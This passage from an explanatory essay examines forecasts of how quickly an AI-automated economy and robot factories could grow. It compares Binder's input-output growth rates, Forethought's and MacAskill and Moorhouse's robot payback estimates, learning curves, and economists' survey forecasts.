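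A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case and does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs around the clock. For computing, Binder used Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many, and people work only 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one server replaces about 130 workers. With its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000, or about $3,300 for each worker replaced.

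The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week the equipment runs. In what the Census Bureau calls emergency operation, plants have staff around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. The last column below assumes that plants never stop. Binder expects an automated economy's operating hours to fall between the two.

| Growth rate per year | Current operation | Emergency operation | No stops |
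|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and fuel as well | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags as well | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy doubles in ten and a half months. After the two remaining deductions, it doubles in 1.2 years in emergency operation and in about nine months in non-stop operation. These figures are based on the assumption that equipment wears out with time. Binder estimates that if it wore out with use instead, the free-labour rate would be 2.5 percentage points lower in emergency operation and about 9 points lower in non-stop operation.

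Replacing workers with robots and computers slows growth surprisingly little. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate in emergency operation falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises to a year and a half. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase doesn't reach the pessimistic end. At a hundred times the central estimate, replacing one worker would take about $330,000 of data centre, nearly five times the yearly wage of $70,000 that Binder assumes.

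This economy's mix of industries is very different from today's. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and steel and other primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. These three industries, together with vehicles, metal products and electronics, grow from about a tenth of output to more than three fifths. Robot-making accounts for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. These shares are measured in present-day dollars, so Binder advises against taking them too literally.

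This change of mix probably explains much of the gap between Binder's result and a cruder estimate. The cruder estimate, based on the Marginal Revolution figures from earlier, limits growth to 0.21 a year even if Americans reinvested everything. Binder gets 0.61 at current operation with free labour, because the fastest-growing economy contains hardly any of the houses, shops and hospitals that make up much of the country's capital. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most of America's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets is in industries that are larger than fast growth requires.

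Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with 45 broad industries. The United States comes out at 0.54, below the 0.61 from the detailed tables, and the average is also 0.54. Germany is slowest at 0.39, a doubling time of 1.8 years, and France is fastest at 0.68, or about one year. These comparisons leave out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where Binder thinks faulty data make the results too high. The agreement suggests that the American result isn't a quirk of American statistics, but it doesn't show much more, since factories in all these countries use similar machinery.

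### Ore, fuel and waiting

Fast growth would force miners to work poorer deposits. Binder assumes that halving the metal content of ore doubles the equipment needed per ton of metal, because miners must process twice as much rock. Copper is probably the most important case. Average ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and about 0.5 per cent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take about as much copper as miners have ever extracted, 800 million tons. The poorest ore miners would have to use would contain 0.37 per cent copper, and each ton of copper from it would take 1.4 times as much equipment as today.

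For an economy ten times as large, the copper content of the ore would fall to about 0.15 per cent and the equipment needed would rise 3.3-fold. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper is scattered among the atoms of ordinary rock instead of forming its own minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron ore is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. That estimate covers a short period, however, because an economy that doubled every 1.2 years would be ten times as large after four years.

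Oil is a more serious problem. People have used 1,572 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that about 500 billion went into making today's buildings and equipment. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion more, counting the oil burned during construction, well beyond what remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, with disastrous effects on the climate.

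Binder therefore also calculated rates for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. In emergency operation, and before accounting for construction lags, the fossil-fuel economy has a rate of 0.79. At the costs expected for 2030, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. At 2023 costs, it is 0.37 with solar panels and batteries. Each case assumes a single source of power for the whole country. Four hours of storage would not last a night, so a real solar economy would need more batteries or another power source.

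These results suggest that the headline rate of 0.59 is too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. In that figure, Binder accounts for both poorer ore and cleaner power by doubling the equipment needed for all mining and drilling, which lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. Applying the same construction lags to the 0.45 rate for solar power with batteries gives about 0.40, or a doubling time of 1.7 years instead of 1.2.

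Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The effective lag is half the construction time, so a six-month lag means that a building takes a year to put up. Tesla's Shanghai factory took only 168 days, and Binder thinks round-the-clock robot crews could finish large plants in three to six months. Slow construction would hurt much more, reducing the 0.79 to 0.46 if the lags were two years for buildings and six months for equipment.

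### Fixed recipes and dollar values

An input-output calculation assumes that each industry buys its inputs in fixed proportions. This can work well over a few years. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Over longer periods, McNerney (2018) notes, rising productivity substantially changes prices and what industries buy from one another. Binder's economy would also have to change far more than America's did between 1945 and 1950, with machinery taking sixteen times its current share of output. The first machine makers to expand might have to use worse sites or less reliable suppliers than the 2017 averages imply, though they could also gain from producing in larger batches.

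The calculation also assumes that doubling every input doubles output. The AK model makes the same assumption, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces other forecasts of explosive growth to that model. The paper predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than those forecasts do. Binder tests the doubling assumption for ore and fuel, but the 2017 calculation doesn't test it for land or water.

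The tables record dollars rather than tons. Price changes alone don't affect the result, but entries that cover many products are a problem. An industry that spends a million dollars on electronics might be buying simple sensors or advanced chips, which take very different equipment to make.

The figures for equipment are coarser still. The tables give purchases for 398 industries but the value of equipment and buildings for only about 70 groups, so Binder assigns each industry the average of its group. A maker of machine tools thus appears to need as much equipment per dollar of output as a maker of lawnmowers. If the main industries needed a fifth more equipment than the tables show, the growth rate would fall by roughly a sixth or slightly more.

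Trade could also distort the results. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy in which American factories make the goods the country now imports, and takes the equipment figures for those factories from American companies in the same industry. Where such companies design products at home and have them built abroad, they sell a lot for each dollar of equipment they own, so the industry looks easier to copy than it is. Errors of this general kind can be large. Multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earn elsewhere, which raises the country's measured output and gives it a growth rate of 1.14, twice the average. A calculation for the whole world would avoid the problem because it would include every supplier.

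A doubling in this calculation means that every industry produces twice as much physical output, and Binder sensibly does not convert this into GDP. Official statistics measure real growth by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell points out that this kind of average works well only under narrow conditions, such as everyone having the same preferences. If machines made most goods very cheap, spending would shift towards whatever stayed expensive, and GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of factories.

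### Old steel mills and thin solar panels

Binder's first calculation probably understates what existing technology could do, because companies chose their 2017 methods for an economy with expensive workers. Later in the series, Binder allowed the methods to change. The safest change is to remove what factories have only because people work in them, such as offices, driver's cabs and personnel departments. Removing these and cutting construction times to the fastest already achieved gives a growth rate of 0.88 in emergency operation.

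The other changes are less certain. One is to bring every plant closer to the productivity of the best. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth makes about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average one, and Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of the gap. Another is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold in 30 years, so it gains almost nothing from making a machine last that long. Factories could also use more robot workers and less of other kinds of machinery. All these changes together raise the rate to about 1.3 or 1.4, a doubling time of around six months.

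Binder found that old factories are another source of fast methods. The maximum rate at which the American economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because most technical progress in manufacturing replaced workers with machines. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill employed fifty workers and a 2017 mill employs five, but the older mill needed less machinery per ton of steel. If robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage, the older mill becomes more economical.

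A computer program then chose the best method for each of 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. With only the most comparable products, such as metals measured by the ton, and without offices and other human needs, the rate is 1.12 a year. Including the less comparable products and the other improvements raises it to between 1.7 and 1.8. Binder's overall estimate is 1 to 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper end depends on comparing machinery across decades by inflation-adjusted prices, which are weak evidence that two machines do the same job.

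Electricity could prevent such fast growth. Binder also calculated how long each industry takes to make enough output to replace its own equipment, including everything its suppliers use. A machine-tool maker and the present power industry each need about a month, but a power industry built from solar panels needs 1.6 years. Relying on solar power would therefore limit growth to 0.64 a year, however fast the other industries are, and the economy as a whole would grow at only 0.48 a year.

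Much of a solar panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. Binder sketched a system designed to last one year, with batteries, 1,000-kilometre power lines and very thin panels. In about ten days, it could generate as much energy as was used to make it. The shortest possible doubling time is 16 days once the panel factories and the time needed to build them are included. Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. The rest of the economy also wouldn't grow that fast. In the fossil-fuel version of the model, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then set the limit.

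### How much would be reinvested

All these growth rates are for an economy that consumes nothing. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would make many more factories worth building, but people would still want to consume something.

Binder writes that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. This must mean half of net output, after repairs, because doubling in 20 months means growing at 0.42 a year, which is half of 0.83, and 0.83 lies between the two rates for emergency operation before mining costs and lags (0.79 and 0.85). If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, reinvesting half of gross output would give a doubling time of about two years. The 20-month figure leaves out costlier mining and construction lags, which raise it to a little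 over two years.

By contrast, the four fifths that Americans consume is a share of gross output, so it can't be compared directly with Binder's half. The next table converts one kind of share into the other for the economy with a maximum rate of 0.79, again with wear of a tenth a year.

| Net reinvestment share | Replication fraction (gross) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
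| 100% | 100% | 0.79 | 11 months |
| 60% | 64% | 0.47 | 18 months |
| 50% | 56% | 0.40 | 21 months |
| 25% | 33% | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| 10% | 20% | 0.08 | 9 years |

An automated economy that kept consuming four fifths of its output would take nine years to double, about ten times as long as one that consumed nothing. The share consumed affects the doubling time more than any other uncertainty in the calculation, except perhaps the cost of computing.

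To choose a share, Binder uses a standard result from economics, the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the maximum growth rate, which is also the return on reinvested output. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait, because they are impatient or because a disaster might prevent them from enjoying it. And η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich, and if η is 1.5, about a third as much.

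The rule comes from weighing consumption now against consumption later. Reinvested output grows at the rate r. The value people place on each unit falls at the rate ρ because they have to wait, and at a further rate of η·g because they will be richer. Saving slightly more stops being worthwhile when r = ρ + η·g, which gives the rule g = (r − ρ)/η.

Binder's results match η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.10 to within rounding. In emergency operation, with a maximum rate of 0.59, the rule gives a growth rate of 0.32 and a doubling time of 2.2 years. Without stops, with a maximum of 0.95, it gives a growth rate of 0.57 and a doubling time of 1.2 years. Dividing each growth rate by its maximum gives net reinvestment shares of 54 and 60 per cent. The shares needed would be slightly lower, about 50 and 55 per cent, because construction lags matter less when growth is slower.

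The doubling time depends heavily on η, which most estimates put between 1 and 2. With a maximum rate of 0.59 and the discount rate ρ still at 0.10, it is 1.4 years if η is 1 and 2.8 years if η is 2. A discount rate of 10 per cent is too high to describe how people save today, because at a real return of about 5 per cent, under the same rule they would cut their consumption by about 3 per cent every year. Such a high rate makes sense only if people in a rapidly changing economy are unusually worried about war, expropriation or some other disaster, which Binder mentions as a possibility.

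The rule also may not predict what anyone would do, because it describes an ideal planner who chooses for everyone. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that a model of this type put the best level of investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time. Either the world was investing far too little or the model left something out, but in both cases the planner's choice was a poor guide to actual spending. The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* says there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy, and tries a range of fixed shares instead.

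### Whether competition would raise the share

Binder's main reason for expecting a high share is competition. Suppose two countries start with the same output and a maximum growth rate of 0.80, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has a little over twice the output of the second. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Fin Moorhouse, Binder argues this makes restraint unstable.

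The argument works even if neither country changes its habits. Together, the two countries at first reinvest 75 per cent of their net output. After five years, the country that saves more has 88 per cent of their combined capacity, and together they reinvest 94 per cent of their net output. Countries also compete today and consume most of their output, but this is weak evidence against Binder, because a thrifty country needs decades to pull far ahead when capital earns 5 per cent.

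Military competition could have the opposite effect, however. A tank can't make another tank, so weapons are a form of consumption in a self-replicating economy. A country that expects a war in ten years should build factories first and weapons later, like the workshop with its order for pumps, but one that fears an attack next year has to build weapons now. If its rivals respond in kind, all of them will grow more slowly. Governments could also slow growth by taxing factory owners heavily and giving the money to people who spend it. Binder replies that the factories would then be built somewhere more permissive. That seems likely if a single American state imposed the tax, but less certain if the few countries able to make the machinery agreed to impose it together.

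Someone who reposted the interview with Moorhouse on a discussion forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, especially of the reinvestment share, because the input-output tables show how fast machines could multiply but not how much of the output their owners would want to reinvest.

Finding demand for so much output would not be much of an obstacle for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At the Ramsey rate of 0.32 a year, tenfold growth takes about seven years, and people's consumption would grow along with the factories. After that, continued doubling would depend on new wants, such as much larger houses, or on governments and companies that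 wanted industrial capacity for its own sake.

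## How quickly robot factories could multiply on Earth

Binder's maximum growth rates apply to an economy that already has its mines, steel mills and machine shops in the right proportions. Today's economy mostly serves consumers, and it has very few robots that could run a factory. Some forecasts avoid this complication by calculating how soon a single robot could earn the price of another.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

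A robot's payback time is its cost divided by the yearly value of its work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts with an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which triples the value of its work. With AI directing it, it could also perform as well as the best human workers, which doubles the value again. The work is then worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 pays for itself in five months.

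William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use similar figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They multiply a $50,000 salary by five and subtract $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and repairs. Binder's robot pays for itself much sooner, mainly because it is cheaper:

| Forecast | Cost of a robot | Yearly value of its work | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months |
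| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | $100,000 | $225,000 | just over 5 months |
| Binder | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks |

Computers have very short payback times too. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder writes that an AI server pays for itself in about a week. Binder's figures, a $425,000 server that replaces about 130 workers at $70,000 a year each, give 17 days. But nobody could double the world's supply of AI servers in 17 days, because the factories that make the chips take years to build.

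The same problem affects robots, because a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Suppose a factory costs $100 million, lasts ten years and makes 1,000 robots a year. It makes 10,000 robots in total, so each one's price includes $10,000 for the factory. But to double the number of robots every year, the owners need a second factory after one year instead of ten. Forethought estimates that this multiplies the factory charge by about ten, which adds $90,000 to the cost of each robot.

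The robot factory's suppliers need new plants as well. Suppose that half of the robot's $100,000 price pays for the use of plants all along the supply chain, and that these last ten years on average. Adding capacity for one more robot a year then takes $500,000 of new plant. If the number of robots grows at a rate g, the owners must buy g new robots a year for each one they have, and must also expand the plants at the same rate. If they spend everything the robots earn, and nothing wears out, then

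240,000 = 50,000 × g + 500,000 × g²

This gives a growth rate of about 0.65 a year, so robots with a five-month payback time double in number in about 13 months. Even that estimate is too fast, because it leaves out the equipment robots need to earn a worker's wage, such as a lathe for a robot machinist.

The payback time isn't a firm minimum either. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such high returns would attract outside investors, so the number of robots could at first grow faster than the robots' own earnings could fund. The limit would then be how many robots the existing factories could make.

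### About a year for the first doublings

According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, which is growth of about 12 per cent a year. Limited demand probably slowed that growth, since most robots could do only a few programmed jobs. The growth rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast factories could make robots that can do any physical work.

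Forethought tentatively estimates that such robots would double in about a year at first, with today's hardware but plenty of AI to control it. It gives most weight to a comparison between equipment and output. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The note prints billions by mistake.) If all of that output had been new equipment for their own use, they would have taken about two years to double their capital. This ratio of output to capital makes *a* 0.48 in the growth equation. Putting new equipment to work immediately would cut the doubling time to 1.4 years, and losing a tenth of it to wear each year would raise the doubling time to 1.8.

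Forethought gets from a doubling time of two years to one by assuming that AI management would cut the time by a factor of two to four. This is the weakest step, and it rests on evidence that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and the best workers up to twice as productive as the average worker. Binder's more cautious assumption about AI managers implies a gain of only about 17 per cent, which would leave Forethought's doubling time at 1.8 years.

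Figures for manufacturing alone also omit mines and power stations, which Binder's input-output tables include. Binder's doubling time is still similar, at about ten and a half months in emergency operation, or 1.2 years after accounting for construction lags and costlier mining. It is similar because the tables allow the economy to shift towards the industries that copy themselves fastest. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison.

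Forethought's other estimate starts from the five-month payback time and adjusts it for the cost of new factories and of building them quickly. Factories now take one to two years to build, and Forethought argues that doubling the robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster. That speedup seems exaggerated, since a factory built in two months would still be ready well within each doubling, but builders can't work that fast today either. The adjustments raise the estimate to one to two years. Replacing the human designers and managers, who might account for half of a robot's cost, lowers it to about one year.

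The appendix to the note ends with a less precise estimate that the first doublings will take a few years rather than months or decades. It mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw on workers, materials and power from a far larger economy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a slower example, in which automated factories need two years to copy themselves and spend 75 per cent of their capacity on doing so. The number of factories grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles in about 2.5 years. With a replication fraction of 50 per cent, it would double in 3.4 years. The two-year copying time is an assumption, but it falls within the one to three years that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for building new power stations and high-tech factories, not counting permits.

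### Learning curves

The cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. If this halved the effort needed to build robots and everything that goes into them, the robots' growth rate would double.

Solar panels are MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example. Since 1976, installed capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold, and the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold. They say the price falls by about 20 per cent each time capacity doubles, although these totals imply about 27 per cent. If the price of a $100,000 humanoid robot fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of the number ever made, it would drop to about $2,500 as that number rose from 100,000 to 10 billion. That price is believable for a machine with about a tenth of a car's mass and similar kinds of parts.

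Forethought gathered estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost in various industries. The estimates range from 1 to 10 for chemicals, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy, with about 3 for the economy as a whole. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling but doesn't publish its raw data. Forethought settles on a range of 1 to 5.

The range makes an enormous difference. The next table starts with a doubling time of one year and shows how much industry would have to grow before it could double every week:

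| Doublings of production that halve the cost | Growth before doubling takes a week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 141,000-fold | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 380 million-fold | 7.6 years |

By the same arithmetic, industry would become infinitely large in less than five years if every three doublings kept halving the cost forever. That is impossible, so learning curves can describe the acceleration only for a limited period.

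Research might not keep up with the number of robots. The figure of three doublings for the whole economy comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues, which measured research spending rather than units produced, so Forethought has to assume that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the same study as evidence against explosive growth, because it found that America must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. Forethought's figure already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, so the disagreement is over whether AI could double useful research, including experiments that take time, every year or faster.

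Natural resources also limit how many robots could be built. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, each using as much power as a human body. That is more than 12,000 robots for every person and a billion times the number built so far. Extending the learning curves that far shortens the doubling time from a year to about six days if five doublings of cumulative production halve the cost, or to nine hours if three do. If one is enough, the doubling time falls to a fraction of a second, so the extrapolation is not credible with learning that fast.

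There are few humanoid robots today, but there are already many steel mills and power stations, so most of industry also has much less room to grow than a billionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people now use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so using 5 per cent would be only about a 500-fold increase. If industry as a whole grew 500-fold and every three doublings halved the cost, its doubling time would fall from a year to about six and a half weeks. If halving the cost took five doublings, the doubling time would fall to three and a half months. Learning curves therefore give some support to doubling times of weeks or months, but very little to doubling times of days, unless machines come to use much less energy.

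### Fruit flies and duckweed

Forethought, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, uses living things to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. A fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Forethought calculates that one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling in a little over a day on average. It considers rats a more cautious comparison because they are stronger than fruit flies and have more capable brains. A rat population can double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

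MacAskill and Moorhouse add the example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. They argue that machines might multiply even faster than living things, because predators, disease and food shortages hold back animal populations, and natural selection doesn't favor changes that are harmful now but would speed up growth later. They don't go as far as predicting such speeds, because factories, unlike living things, need planning permission.

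These examples show that complicated things that move on their own can copy themselves within days, but a fruit fly starts with much easier materials than a factory does. Its food contains ready-made amino acids and sugars. Imported building blocks like these also let the model cells described earlier copy themselves much faster. Duckweed is a better comparison because it lives on sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, but it makes only more duckweed, whereas robots would also have to make furnaces, trucks and microchips. Energy would be another obstacle, since even the very thin solar panels Binder sketches would need at least 16 days to double.

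The miniature machine shop described earlier may be a more ordinary route to doubling times of weeks. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, the shop's designer estimated that it could double in about five weeks if it also ran around the clock and used equipment that wears out sooner. A full-sized shop with human staff would need about a year. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up when they shrink, and nobody has built a miniature shop like this.

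MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that industry could keep accelerating for longer than software could. If the number of factories making both robots and AI chips doubles, and the additional AI improves efficiency at all, output more than doubles. A shortage of computers eventually limits improvements to software alone, but a growing industry can make more computers. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill likewise present the case for self-improvement as stronger for physical industry than for software. The argument is sound, but it concerns how long growth could accelerate rather than how fast it would be.

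### Why the first doubling takes longest

Even if AI could do every job tomorrow, Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double. A simple model shows why. Suppose investors put a share s of today's GDP each year into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. Let K be the value of the sector's equipment, measured in years of today's GDP. Each year the sector adds g·K from its own output and receives s from outside, so after t years

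K = (s/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which is assumed not to grow. If this takes equipment worth c years of GDP, the first doubling takes

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g·c/s)

The table uses a growth rate of 0.6 a year and equipment worth three years of GDP:

| Share of today's GDP invested in the new sector | First doubling of total output | Second doubling | Third doubling |
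|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

The first doubling is slow because the new sector must grow from nothing to the size of the whole existing economy. Later doublings get steadily faster, approaching the sector's own doubling time of just under 1.2 years. Binder's version of the model gives similar results, about five years with a share of 13 per cent and about twelve with 0.1 per cent. Americans now invest roughly 13 per cent in buildings and equipment, including houses.

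The outside share affects the date of the first doubling but has almost no effect on later growth, because outside investment soon becomes unimportant. In the 13 per cent case, the new sector's own output accounts for about 93 per cent of its growth by the time total output has doubled. Halving the outside share delays the schedule by roughly one doubling time, a little over a year.

The share of output that the new sector reinvests matters far more. If the sector gave half its net output to consumers, g would fall to 0.3. The first doubling would then take 6.9 years with an outside share of 13 per cent, and later doublings would approach 2.3 years rather than 1.2.

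Binder also modelled the transition with 71 separate industries. In this model, output of machinery and metals can double within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

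Reusing existing buildings and machinery saves a few months at most. Much of the economy's surplus, such as housing, is of little use for making machines, and people still need most of the rest. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction in the short run, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. More people might even work in factories for a while.

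### What would slow growth and what would only delay it

A one-time delay pushes back every later doubling by the same amount, while a delay that recurs with each new factory lowers the growth rate, as does a shortage that gets worse as industry expands.

Advanced chips could cause either kind of problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought chip-making might be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic costs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. But Binder also admitted not having studied the industry in detail, and a shortage might not show up in the tables if it falls within a broader category. Another reader suggested that the extreme ultraviolet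 machines that print the finest circuits would be hard to multiply, but that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make.

How quickly robot factories could multiply depends mainly on how much computing each robot needs. At Binder's central estimate, one server with eight chips can run about 30 robots around the clock, so 20 million robots would need about 5 million chips. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the same 20 million would need more than 500 million chips. Waiting for the first new chip plants would only delay growth. But if chip output could double only every three years, and each robot still needed the same number of chips, the number of robots would eventually double only every three years too.

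Tasks that still need people limit growth in a similar way to imported parts. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings. Reducing the human share to one task in forty would allow only one more doubling, just as halving a factory's imported parts would.

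Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, forecast much slower growth because they treat such tasks as "weak links", which hold back total output however cheap everything else becomes. They fitted a model to American economic history and ran it forward. Automation speeds up growth in the model, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. If people always have to do a few of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them.

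Binder's calculation of the twentyfold limit already assumes that extra machines can't make up for missing workers, so the two sides agree about weak links more than their forecasts suggest. They differ mainly over how soon machines will be able to do nearly everything. Binder assumes full automation from the start, while Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are automated gradually, at a pace based on the past. They estimated that pace partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and they warn that their numbers are likely to change. If AI learned to do most of the remaining work within a few years, their model's slow start would not apply. A permanent weak link in mining, construction or manufacturing would still end fast growth, but one in babysitting would not, because factories can multiply without it.

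Slow adoption would mostly delay the start of rapid growth. Binder compares AI workers to skilled people arriving in an economy, who can start work without much new infrastructure, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In the simple transition model, if very cautious investors put in 0.1 per cent of GDP instead of 13 per cent, the first doubling would come eight years later, but the growth rate after that would be the same. Slow adoption would lower the growth rate only if it delayed every new factory, for example because each owner insisted on a long trial first.

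Some kinds of regulation could slow growth more than others. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out the time companies spend waiting for permits. These waits need not slow growth much, because a plant that nobody has started to build ties up no machinery, and owners could apply years ahead. With yearly doubling and a two-year wait, however, they would always need pending applications for three times as much industry as already existed. An agency that could approve only a fixed number of plants each year would turn exponential growth into linear growth. A lawsuit that stopped work on half-built plants would also lower the growth rate, because it would leave finished equipment idle.

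MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a single permissive country would be enough to get around such rules. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's industry doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed flat, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in less than seven years. But a small country would probably have to import chips and machine tools at first, so an agreement among the countries that make them could still slow growth everywhere for as long as it held.

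Most economists' forecasts are far below any of these growth rates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of five groups that included economists and employees of AI companies, every group's median forecast was American GDP growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. Binder also criticises one well-known estimate, of about 1 per cent of GDP over a decade, for assuming that AI would hardly improve after 2023.

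The survey doesn't fully support that explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists also considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which robots can do every task in autonomous factories. On average, they gave it a 14 per cent chance. Even assuming it happened, their median forecast was growth of only 3.5 per cent a year, which would make GDP 25 per cent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 per cent would.

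At 3.5 per cent, GDP takes 20 years to double. Some of the gap could come from measurement, because GDP can grow much more slowly than the number of machines when the machines' products become cheap. The economists may also expect robots to spread slowly after 2030, or people to consume most of what the robots make. But a forecast of slow growth is not a reason for growth to be slow, and the survey's headline numbers don't show which of these limits the economists had in mind.
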